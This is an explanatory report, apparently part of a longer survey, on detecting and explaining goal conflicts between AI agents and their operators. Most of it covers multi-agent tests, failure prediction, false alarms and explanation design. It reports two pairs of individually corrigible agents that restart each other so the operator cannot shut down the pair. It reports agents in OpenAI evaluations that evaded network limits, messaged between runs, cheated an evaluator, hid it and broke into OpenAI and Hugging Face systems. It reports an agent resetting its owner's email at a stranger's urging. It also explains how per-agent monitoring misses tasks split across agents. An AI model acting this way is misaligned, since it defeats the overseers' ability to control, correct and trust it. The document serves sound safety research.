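Developers who want to prevent such problems usually test one agent at a time. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that safety often doesn't carry over from the members to the group. A group can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has alone, and it can lack good properties they all share.

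One property he discusses is corrigibility, which means that an agent lets its operators stop or correct it. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. In a simple invented example, two agents keep a website running. Each stops at once when the operator tells it to, and each restarts its partner if the partner has stopped. Each passes a corrigibility test on its own. When they work together, the operator stops the first agent and the second restarts it. The operator then stops the second, and the first restarts it. Neither agent disobeys, but the operator can't shut down the pair without stopping both at the same moment.

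Groups of agents can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four favoured the wrong option, but individual agents held additional facts that should have reversed the choice. Across 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A model can therefore score almost perfectly when tested as a single agent, even though groups of agents running that model usually choose wrongly.

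In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. Each began requesting a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Frequent requests are a reasonable way for one agent to serve its operator, but when every agent makes them, hardly any operator gets what they wanted. This happens even though no agent has a goal that its own operator would object to.

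Monitoring has the same weakness if it follows each agent separately. Anderson describes a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. No single agent's record revealed the purpose. As far as he knows, all current monitoring follows individual agents. Developers seldom test groups of agents before release either. Anderson found only two multi-agent evaluations in the documents that companies publish with new models: some basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business contest.

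Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started a project at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. That was harmless, but many agents on a team could also make the same harmful choice, so Anderson wants monitors to be different models, ideally from a different family. This may help less than he hopes, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that models from different developers can share errors too.

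### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Agents at OpenAI departed from their operators' intentions as a group, outside any experiment on teamwork and with no person directing the individual steps. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 United Nations brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes how agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations evaded network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to conceal it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

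This was a goal conflict in the sense used here, regardless of how the agents work internally. OpenAI ran the evaluations to find out what its agents could do, and agents that cheat make the results useless for that purpose.

The activity took place between May and July 2026, so it may have lasted anywhere from just over a month to three months. The dates don't show when OpenAI first noticed any part of it. But Anderson reports that OpenAI once cleared the message board the agents were using without detecting it, and that the agents later set it up again. The company evidently had access to signs of the conflict before anybody recognised them.

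Anderson also notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems during the evaluations that led to the break-in. The incident therefore shows how long a departure can continue when nobody is watching for it, but it doesn't show that those systems would have missed the agents' behaviour. Anderson's remark covers only the evaluations, while the Panel also counts training runs, so it is unclear whether monitoring was off throughout.

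A check for messages between runs could have been useful without inferring any agent's goal. Runs that are supposed to be separate normally exchange no messages, so even one is worth investigating. Such a check avoids most of the false alarms that make a user's interruptions so hard to interpret, but somebody has to watch the connections between agents as well as the agents themselves.

The agents' reasons are harder to establish. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already taking part, and Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the activity. He cautions against concluding that the group corrupted well-behaved members. Agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may mainly have given them an excuse. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating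 agent made them more inclined to defer to others. If so, training agents to cooperate may also make them slower to object when the group departs from what its operators want.

### Whose goal is the agent's?

So far the operators have wanted the same thing, or at least haven't disagreed openly. When they do disagree, as the chief executive and the engineer did when they gave one agent opposite orders, whatever the agent does blocks somebody's goal. If a detector compares the agent's actions with "the user's" goal, whether it raises an alarm depends on which user its designer had in mind.

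The usual solution is to rank the people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues call the person who sets up an agent and controls its permissions its *owner*, and anyone else who deals with the agent a *non-owner*. In February 2026, they let 20 AI researchers spend two weeks interacting with agents and trying to make them fail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and had email accounts, chat, long-term memory and control of their own virtual machines.

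In one case, a non-owner asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret. Ash agreed, but then disclosed that a secret existed. The non-owner asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and after further pressure it suggested resetting its email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and confirmed when Ash asked again. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail, but never properly verified that the secret was gone.

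Ash did ask for confirmation, but not from its owner, who needed a working email account. A rule that only the owner may approve drastic actions would have prevented the loss. It wouldn't have resolved the conflict over whether Ash should keep a stranger's secret from its owner, where both people had reasonable wishes.

Ranking people also requires knowing who is speaking. Shapira and colleagues found that agents obeyed unauthorised people who weren't their owners, and that people could impersonate others because a name displayed in a chat doesn't prove identity. The agents also rarely recognised when a decision was beyond their competence and was their owner's to make.

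The study shows that such failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues say they didn't try to estimate how often. The participants were deliberately trying to cause trouble. The set-up also went against the guidance for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, which isn't meant to be used by several people at once. But an office that shares one assistant among its staff would also be going against that guidance, and the staff might not know it.

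A ranking doesn't help when people have equal standing. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) recommend handling disagreements according to what they are about. A disagreement about facts calls for more information, competing plans call for discussion, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. They also warn that an agent that merges several people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed.

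Suppose two operators want to search the north bank because a family is missing there, and a third wants to search the south bank because a bridge is about to collapse. The agent recommends the north bank as the best plan for the team. The third operator may assume that the agent has information about the bridge, when it only counted votes. If the agent instead says that the operators disagree about which danger should take priority, the third operator can argue for the south bank. Mirsky and colleagues therefore favour systems that let users see and challenge the premises behind a recommendation, and that don't invent a consensus when people's values differ.

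### How good are agents as teammates?

If tests on single agents reveal so little about teams, an alternative is to test an agent inside one. Wu, Pappu and colleagues did this in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), using 18 models and 240 tasks based on accident reports, clinical cases, negotiations and coding problems. Each task had three versions. In the first, the model worked alone with all the facts. In the second, it joined a small team in which nothing went wrong. In the third, a teammate caused trouble, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut or withholding a fact. Wu and colleagues scored a model only on tasks it could solve alone, so that a low score would reflect poor teamwork rather than lack of ability.

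The troublesome teammate followed a script. Language models classified each message from the model under test, and the classification determined the teammate's next line. The other teammates were language models too. A program checked the final result in each case.

Every model did worse when a teammate caused trouble, by between 20 and 47 points out of 100. Gemini 4 Argon had the best overall score, 76.6 at its normal setting and 82.2 when it reasoned for longer. The table gives the scores of six models on some of the eight aspects of teamwork:

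| Model | Overall | Resisting unsafe pressure | Reporting misconduct | Sharing information | Taking over flawed work | Handling conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 | 98 | 100 | 94 | 98 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 | 97 | 100 | 91 | 84 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0 | 93 | 100 | 92 | 64 | 8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 59.9 | 94 | 98 | 52 | 81 | 10 |
| Grok 4.7 | 55.6 | 94 | 100 | 24 | 86 | 45 |
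| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 30.6 | 56 | 56 | 18 | 9 | 53 |

The tasks in the last column come closest to goal conflict. A teammate on the model's own side of a negotiation insists on its preferred division and threatens to leave. The model scores 1 for reaching the deal that is best for the whole team, 0.5 for holding firm without reaching it, and 0 for giving in. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the best deal in only 14 per cent of these conflicts. Their average score was about 16 per cent of the maximum, so they must have given in roughly four times out of five.

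Nemotron, the second-weakest model overall, scored 53, only three points more than a model would get by refusing every compromise and never finding a good deal. The column therefore reflects both refusal to compromise and skill at finding good deals.

The same flagship models almost always refused unsafe shortcuts and reported misconduct. They apparently recognise a conflict when a teammate asks for something plainly wrong, but yield when the teammate is merely insistent. This is worrying for mixed teams, where most disagreements involve insistence rather than plainly wrong requests. But Wu and colleagues used no human teammates, and a model might treat a demanding operator differently from a scripted teammate. A person can also legitimately overrule an agent, which a fellow negotiator can't do.

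An agent that gives in also makes a conflict harder to detect. The log shows opposing commands when the search robot and its operator fight over the steering, but when an agent drops its user's goal because a teammate insists, the team looks harmonious, as Volkova's drone team did on its agreed route. The user can discover that the goal was dropped only by comparing the result with the original request.

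## How early can a team's failure be predicted?

A warning is useful only if it comes while someone can still change the outcome. By the time a user compares the finished work with the original request, the work is already damaged.

### When is a warning early enough?

An operator who receives a warning has to understand it and then act on it. A warning is therefore useful only if

time to detect + time to understand + time to act < time to harm,

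where the times to detection and to harm both run from the start of the conflict. In other words, the lead time has to be longer than the operator needs to understand and act.

In the earlier example, a drone starts flying back to base to save its battery while its operator wants it to search. The probability that it is saving its battery rises to 0.28, 0.58, 0.83 and 0.94 over its first four steps towards base, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 warns the operator only at the fourth step. If each step takes 10 seconds, the warning comes after 40 seconds. If the target leaves the camera's range 60 seconds after the drone first heads for base, and the drone needs 5 seconds to turn round, the operator has 15 seconds to understand the warning and order the drone to turn round.

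Many people would need longer. In Pizziol and colleagues' flight simulator, half of the pilots took at least 18 seconds to do anything relevant about a disconnected autopilot. A threshold of 0.8 would give the drone's operator 25 seconds, but the slowest of those pilots took 37. An operator that slow would need the warning within 18 seconds, when the drone has taken only one step and the probability of failure is 0.28. Even if the monitor's probabilities are accurate, a warning at that point would be wrong 72 per cent of the time.

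Software could save time by stopping the drone itself, without waiting for the operator to understand the warning. But then nobody would check whether the warning was right before the software interrupted the search.

### What a team's first minutes reveal

Researchers have tried to use the way a human team starts to predict how it will perform. Much of the data comes from ASIST (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that studied AI that observes a team and advises it. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes the several versions of the computer game Minecraft that the programme built for this purpose.

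In the programme's third study, 111 teams of three people carried out simulated search-and-rescue missions. A medic treated victims, an engineer cleared obstacles and a transporter moved victims. Each team had two missions of 17 minutes, starting with two minutes of planning. Most teams had an adviser, either a person or one of six AI systems.

Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath (2025), in *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue*, used only transcripts of what team members said. One algorithm identified 12 topics from the words that tended to occur together. Another sorted the 222 missions into eight clusters according to how much of each topic they contained. The researchers then tried to predict a mission's cluster from the beginning of its transcript. A longer paper, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, adds a baseline:

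| Part of the transcript used | Clusters predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (always guessing the largest cluster) | 15.8% |
| First 10% | 47% |
| First 30% | 76% |
| First 50% | 90% |

These predictions come early enough to be useful, since about 15 minutes remain after the first tenth of a mission. However, the accuracy figures are for predicting a mission's cluster rather than its score. Average scores ranged from 421 to 635 points across clusters, with standard deviations of 116 to 170 points within each cluster. The clusters explained 18.5 per cent of the variance in scores. Even knowing a mission's cluster for certain would therefore reduce the typical error in predicting its score by only about 10 per cent, because √(1 − 0.185) is about 0.90.

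The accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated. The full transcript, including its first half, determines the cluster. The researchers derived the topics and clusters from the same missions they used for testing. Seven of the eight clusters consisted mainly of first missions or mainly of second missions, so they partly reflect the team's experience, which an adviser would already know.

The 2025 paper proposes that an adviser check which cluster the team is in after 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent of a mission, and intervene if the team seems to be doing badly. After interventions by the University of Southern California's existing AI adviser, teams moved to a better cluster in 32.5 per cent of cases and to a worse one in 20 per cent. With the other five existing advisers, moves to a worse cluster were slightly more common than moves to a better one. However, the Californian adviser worked with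 many low-performing teams, which had more room to improve. Pynadath, who co-wrote both papers, helped to build that adviser.

These predictions concern poor performance in general and don't distinguish a team with conflicting goals from one that is merely slow or disorganised. The score depended on the number of rescues, which all three members were supposed to want.

Demir, Cooke, Gorman and colleagues studied teams of two people and a software pilot, who flew simulated reconnaissance missions and communicated by text. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* reports that teams with an artificial member communicated more rigidly than all-human teams, which made them perform worse when they met an unexpected obstacle. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review, reports that such teams also scored lower on coordinated awareness of the situation,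 and says this was because the software failed to anticipate what its teammates needed.

This is again evidence about failure in general, since a pilot that doesn't anticipate its teammates' needs may still share their goal. We also can't tell from it how accurately an observer could have predicted which teams would fail. Gorman and colleagues later developed a way of measuring how the people and machines in a team behave before, during and after a disturbance. The National Academies call it promising but say such methods need more development and validation.

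*Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues, 2026) followed 103 pairs of programming students through a month-long project and asked them three times how much they and their partners used AI. Pairs who disagreed at the start about which of them used it more tended to get lower final scores, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). Disagreement in the two later surveys had no significant relation to the score. These students had false beliefs about how their partners worked, but they could still have had the same goal.

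### Can an agent's first steps show that it will fail?

Software can record every step of a language-model agent's run, which should make early prediction easier. Reported accuracy is high for several systems, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

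Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that such figures can be misleading. In their example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that ignores the runs and gives each one its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.9. Of the 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, with each tie counting as half. But it can't tell which attempts at the same task will fail.

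The researchers therefore compared failed and successful runs by the same agent on the same task. The table shows the AUROC for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, where a turn is one step of the agent's work:

| What the predictor used | Comparing runs across all tasks | Comparing runs of the same task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
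| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Only the failure rate on that task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In the early turns, the predictor was little better than chance at telling which attempt would fail. For a stronger coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the same-task figure was still about 0.50 after 20 turns. In a comparison of 17 models, the failures of more capable models were generally harder to predict. If this continues, early prediction will get harder as agents improve.

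Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also used recorded runs to simulate stopping agents after five turns. With a fixed budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes), stopping bad runs helped the agent solve more tasks only if the same-task AUROC was at least 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Existing early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. That threshold applies to stopping runs to save computation, not to warnings that only make an agent pause.

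Agents' own confidence also predicts failure poorly early in a run. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models research difficult questions on the web and state their confidence after every step. At the end of a run, this confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the uncertainty measures they tested, including stated confidence, exceeded 0.60. These figures compare runs across different questions, so even the weak early signal may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions.

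One reason early predictions of failure can be wrong is that agents often change direction. In one run, an agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 per cent over the first four searches as it tried different combinations of clues. It then found the right person, and its confidence rose to 95 per cent. A monitor that stopped the agent when its confidence was lowest would have prevented it from finding the answer. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, 87 per cent of runs contained at least one such change of direction.

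Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted failure from the internal activations of small language models after a single round of a crafting game or a shopping task. In the best case, stopping runs early saved 60 per cent of the tokens when the target was to let 90 per cent of the eventually successful runs finish. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspect that such signals mainly reflect how hard the task is. When they examined activations from coding agents, the AUROC within a task averaged about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. But they studied different models and tasks, so this doesn't prove that the signals in the crafting game and the shopping task reflected only difficulty.

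Early prediction may also work when the cause of a failure occurs early. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) studied agents whose tools return unreliable information. Features of the first tool call, such as how many words the result shared with the question, helped predict whether the agent would fail. By the same logic, a conflict in an agent's instructions might be detectable early, but goal drift can't be detected before it begins.

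*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests a later warning. Its monitor reads the task and a coding agent's most recent steps, and raises no alarm in the first 20 steps of a run of up to 100. With thresholds set to stop about 5 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 15 to 20 per cent of the tokens. In another test, the researchers allowed it to stop 25 per cent of such runs, then restarted every stopped run and let the new attempt reuse earlier code changes. The share of tasks solved rose from 66.6 to 71.8 per cent, compared with 66.8 per cent when the new attempt started from scratch. A late warning can therefore be useful if the team can reuse the work already done.

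### How long can a team still recover?

An agent may still be able to succeed after its first mistake. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the *point of no return*, after which an agent can no longer recover. They restarted coding agents from different steps of 107 failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each step.

They also asked four language models to identify where each run had gone wrong. At 66 per cent of the steps the models named, the agent's chance of success didn't drop. Only 7 of 188 answers identified the decisive step. A monitor that raised an alarm at every apparent mistake would therefore often interrupt an agent that was as likely to succeed as before.

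The same method could measure the time to harm in a goal conflict. Researchers could restart a run from successive steps, have an operator override the agent at each one, and find the last step at which the override still lets the operator achieve their goal. This would work for code or a simulated drone, but not for a published secret, because restoring an earlier state would not make it private again.

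The experiments on language-model agents all predict failure in general. Tests of code or answers also miss some goal conflicts. An agent that fixes a bug and then publishes its operator's private data may pass the tests, so a predictor trained on the test results would learn to count such runs as successes.

### Changing the task so that goals show sooner

A team can also speed up detection by changing the task. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) measure a task's *worst-case distinctiveness*, which is the largest number of steps a member can take along a shortest route to its goal before an observer can tell which goal it is pursuing. They then look for actions they can forbid to reduce this number without lengthening the shortest route to any goal.

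Suppose a drone starts in the middle square of the bottom row of a five-by-five grid. The area to search is in the top left corner and the base is in the top right. The drone can move up, left or right, one square at a time. Each corner is two columns and four rows away, so the shortest route to either takes six steps. If the drone flies straight up, its first four steps fit both goals. Only the fifth step, left or right along the top row, reveals its goal, so the worst-case distinctiveness is four.

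Now suppose the team bars the drone from entering the square above its starting point. Its first step must then be left or right, and no shortest route to the search area starts with a step right. The worst-case distinctiveness falls to zero, and both routes still take six steps. At 10 seconds per step, an observer can identify the goal after 10 seconds instead of 50. If harm would occur after 60 seconds and the drone needs 5 seconds to turn round, the operator has 45 seconds to respond instead of 5.

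The guarantee depends on the drone taking a shortest route. A drone that can take two extra steps could reach base by going left once, up four times and then right three times. Its first five steps would look like a shortest route to the search area, with or without the forbidden square. Like goal inference, the method needs a complete list of possible goals.

The idea could still be useful for software agents, whose designers control which actions are available. For example, if the agent that extracted the subtitles from a video and then deleted the video had needed separate permission to delete files, its request would have revealed the unwanted step before the video was deleted.

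### How many warnings would be false?

Earlier warnings usually mean more false alarms. Suppose a team flies 1,000 missions and 5 per cent of them involve a goal conflict. The monitor catches 80 per cent of the conflicts and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other missions:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No conflict | 95 | 855 | 950 |

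Only 40 of the 135 warnings, or about 30 per cent, are correct. Because conflicts are so rare here, halving the false-alarm rate would raise this share to 46 per cent, while catching every conflict would raise it to just 34 per cent.

Even a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent per mission is hard to achieve, because a monitor makes many checks during a mission. If it makes 100 independent checks and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance per check, it is 63 per cent. In practice, several false alarms may occur in the same mission, which lowers the share of missions affected. Ruan and colleagues point out that two checks that each wrongly stop 2 per cent of successful runs will together stop 4 per cent if they stop different runs, but only 2 per cent if they stop the same ones.

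### What do operators do when most alarms are false?

People often ignore some alarms when they are unreliable. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If our operator acted on a random 30 per cent of the warnings, they would respond to only 12 of the team's 50 conflicts, even though the monitor had detected 40, and to about 28 false alarms.

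Experienced operators can handle false alerts better if they have another way to check them. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, about 45 per cent of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored the true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they evidently weren't relying on the alert alone. An operator who learns about an agent's goal only from the monitor can't check a warning this way.

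Responding to every warning can also do harm. Suppose a response to a true warning saves the mission with probability *r*, and a response to a false alarm ruins it with probability *d*. In the 1,000 missions, the expected change in the number of successes is

40*r* − 95*d*.

If *r* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, the team saves 20 missions and ruins 19.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found a similar problem when they gave warnings to language-model agents. Their monitor predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or sent the agent a warning. On a set of research questions, undoing actions reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64 to 38 per cent but left GLM-4.7's about the same. The damage therefore depended heavily on how well the agent handled interruptions.

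Interventions helped slightly in a household simulation where one agent failed 89 per cent of the time. In a pilot test, they rescued 12 per cent of the runs that would have failed and ruined 56 per cent of those that would have succeeded. Because few runs would have succeeded without intervention, the net effect was still a gain of about 4.5 percentage points (0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56).

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot on 50 tasks before using a monitor. That may be enough when failure is common. But if only 5 per cent of missions involve a goal conflict, 50 missions would contain only two or three, too few to estimate how often a warning would help.

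## Can a conflict be explained to the team, and does the explanation help?

Operators can need an explanation as well as a warning, because someone who gets a warning in time may still not know what to do. Most of the pilots in Pizziol and colleagues' simulator noticed that the autopilot had interrupted their descent, but nearly all of them thought the autopilot had broken down.

### What an explanation has to contain

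To act on a goal conflict, an operator needs to know which goals clash, whose goals they are, what evidence there is and what choice remains. For the search robot, a full explanation might read: "The safety procedure is taking the robot back to base, but you are steering it towards the target. The battery is at 12 per cent. Identifying the target would use 5 per cent and the trip back to base would use 10 per cent. You can let the robot return now, or identify the target and lose the robot."

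If the explanation leaves out the conflicting goals, the operator may conclude that the robot is faulty. If it leaves out whose goals they are, the operator can't tell whom to talk to, for example when a colleague wrote the safety procedure. Including the evidence lets the operator check for a false alarm. An operator who understands all this may still do the wrong thing if the explanation doesn't include the alternative.

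An early experiment with pilots suggests that the alternative to explaining a conflict matters a lot. In *GHOST* (2002), Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron had pilots fly a simulated route from Blagnac airport to Francazal, where fog made landing dangerous. The safe choice was to fly back to Blagnac. None of the seven pilots who flew without help did so. Four crashed, and three landed through a chance gap in the fog.

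For another 12 pilots, an experimenter briefly blanked the instrument they were using to find Francazal and put two short warnings in its place. The central display then showed the explanation "Low visibility on Francazal, fly back to Blagnac". Nine of the 12 turned back. Two of the others said they had carried on to test the simulator. The third had already circled Francazal five times when the messages came, and never noticed them.

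The researchers had started with the message "Don't land", which pilots ignored because they took it for a bug in the simulator. When the message was changed to "Fly back to Blagnac" or "Immediate overshoot" (an order to abandon the approach), pilots acted at once. This comparison is informal, since the researchers changed the wording during the study and give no separate figures for each version. Pilots could also obey the new orders without understanding the reason for them. And no machine was pursuing a goal of its own, so the experiment is better evidence about wording than about conflicts between people and agents.

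### A message to the robot's operator

The search-robot researchers also tested an explanation, which *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, 2011) describes in most detail. When the battery failed, the camera picture that operators were staring at disappeared for one second. A message then replaced it for three seconds, explaining that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. The message stayed on top of the restored picture for three more seconds. The robot stood still throughout.

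Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010), in *Authority management in human-robot systems*, published the first results. The later reports give different counts:

| Report | Operators who saw the message | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Mercier and colleagues | 12 | 10 gave control back at once, one took 26 seconds and one held on for 50 |
| Dehais and colleagues | 11 | 10 let the robot return and one held on for 50 seconds |
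| Tessier and Dehais | 11 | 9 gave control back at once and two did not |

These counts are probably compatible. Dehais and colleagues excluded one person because of a problem with the eye-tracker. If that person gave control back at once, then so did nine of the remaining 11, while one did so after 26 seconds and one never did. These last two operators had understood the message but thought they had time before the battery ran out.

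Dehais and colleagues also report a control group that got no message, in which 8 of 12 operators kept trying to identify the target. They say they assigned people to the two groups at random. If the message had made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred.

However, the control group may not be new. Mercier and colleagues present the operators without a message as an earlier, separate experiment. *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) reports that experiment more fully, and the ages of its 13 operators match the control group's almost exactly if one 23-year-old is left out. The education figures match less well. If these are mostly the same people, the control group adds little to the earlier finding that nine of 13 operators missed the alarms. And if the researchers tested one group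 after the other, differences between the groups could explain part of the result, though probably not a gap this large.

The operators had learned beforehand that they should let the robot go home immediately if its battery was low, and had practised this once, so the message only had to remind them. It appeared when the battery failed, before a struggle over the steering could develop, so the experiment doesn't show that an explanation can end a struggle already under way. The message also didn't indicate how long the battery would last, which is what the two slow operators most needed to know.

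### Was it the message or the missing picture?

Dehais and colleagues removed the picture because an ordinary alarm only adds information, and operators with attentional tunnelling must stop looking at something else before they can take it in. But the procedure also displayed the message and stopped the robot. No group experienced only one of these three changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

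Eye tracking showed that during the blank second, before any message appeared, 9 of the 11 operators looked at another part of the screen, including five who looked at the battery gauge and three who looked at the panel showing that the robot was returning to base. Removing the picture was apparently enough to redirect their gaze to the right information. Because the message appeared a second later, we don't know whether they would have understood that information without it.

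In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) tested a way of getting attention without explanation. Twenty-two air traffic controllers worked through two demanding simulations in which alerts warned that aircraft were too close together. In one simulation, the whole screen turned a transparent orange-red for 0.3 seconds with each alert. Nobody had told the controllers what the flash meant, and only half of them worked it out. The others thought it was a fault or an attempt to distract them.

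| | Alerts detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| No flash, all controllers | 57.9% | 9.7 seconds |
| Flash, all controllers | 69.4% | 6.4 seconds |
| Flash, controllers who understood it | 91.7% | 3.6 seconds |
| Flash, controllers who did not understand it | 47.0% | 9.5 seconds |

Controllers who didn't understand the flash did no better with it than without it. This suggests that people need to know what a signal means for it to help, but the controllers weren't randomly assigned to understand the flash. The more attentive ones may have both spotted more alerts and guessed its purpose. Telling a randomly chosen half what the flash meant would be a better test.

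Blanking a display can also do harm. Saint-Lot and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing information made controllers respond faster to alarms but harmed their main task. The transparent flash did not measurably harm the main task. Dehais and colleagues recommend removing a display only as a last resort in very dangerous situations, because losing information can itself be dangerous.

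### Finding the facts that the operator lacks

All the robot's operators got the same message, although they may have been missing different facts. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) proposes fitting the explanation to the listener. An agent plans with a model of the task, such as how much charge it has and how much energy each action takes. The operator has a different model, in which the agent's plan may look foolish. An explanation is a set of changes to the operator's model that makes the agent's plan the best one in that model too. Model reconciliation means finding such a set, preferably the smallest.

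*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes this as a search through the facts that the agent could give the user. Suppose the operator and the robot both want the target identified if the robot can still get home afterwards, and otherwise want the robot to leave at once. They differ on three facts:

| Fact | In the robot's model | In the operator's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Charge in the battery | 12% | 60% |
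| Charge needed to identify the target | 5% | 3% |
| Charge needed for the trip home | 10% | 5% |

The robot should leave at once if

charge < charge for identification + charge for the trip home.

In the robot's model, 12 is less than 15, so it leaves. In the operator's picture, 60 is far more than 8, so leaving makes no sense. The search tries each fact alone and then each pair:

| Facts given to the operator | Charge | Charge needed | Best plan in the operator's picture |
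|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 12 | 3 + 5 = 8 | Identify the target first |
| Identification | 60 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Identify the target first |
| Trip home | 60 | 3 + 10 = 13 | Identify the target first |
| Charge and identification | 12 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Identify the target first |
| Identification and trip home | 60 | 5 + 10 = 15 | Identify the target first |
| Charge and trip home | 12 | 3 + 10 = 13 | Leave at once |

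The smallest explanation therefore consists of the battery's remaining charge and the charge needed for the trip home. An operator who learns only that the battery is low can believe it and still reasonably think there is time to identify the target, as the two slow operators did.

There can be more than one smallest explanation. If identifying the target actually took 8 per cent of the charge, giving the operator that figure and the charge would also be enough, because 12 is less than 8 + 5. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value such formally equivalent explanations differently. An operator looking at the target through the camera might prefer the figure for identification, because it is easier to judge than the charge needed for a trip across unseen ground.

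The search also grows quickly with the number of differing facts. Three facts form eight possible sets and 20 form more than a million, so software can't try them all in a complex task.

A harder problem is that the software needs an accurate model of what the operator believes. If the model wrongly includes how much charge the trip home uses, the software will state only the battery's charge and the explanation will fail. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a later empirical study, reports that even with a good model of the listener, it is hard to allow for people's cognitive abilities and unstated preferences.

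### When the operator still objects

Sharing the facts can help distinguish a misunderstanding from a goal conflict. If the operator wants the robot back and accepts the two missing facts, the objection should disappear. If the operator accepts all three facts and still wants the robot to stay, they probably rank identifying the target above getting the robot home, a disagreement that more information about the battery won't settle.

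*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) points out that preferences can also be part of the model. The explanation could then include that the safety procedure ranks a safe return first. The operator would understand why the robot is leaving but could still object. A successful explanation of a goal conflict may therefore reveal the disagreement without resolving it.

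An operator who still objects after hearing the facts does not necessarily have a conflicting goal. They may doubt the figures or have information that the robot's software lacks. The two slow operators had understood the message but disagreed with its urgency, apparently because they expected the battery to last longer. It would help to ask, "If the battery had only enough charge for the trip home, would you still stay?" An operator who answers yes has a different goal, while one who answers no is disputing the state of the battery. An operator who stops objecting may also still have a conflicting goal but have given up arguing.

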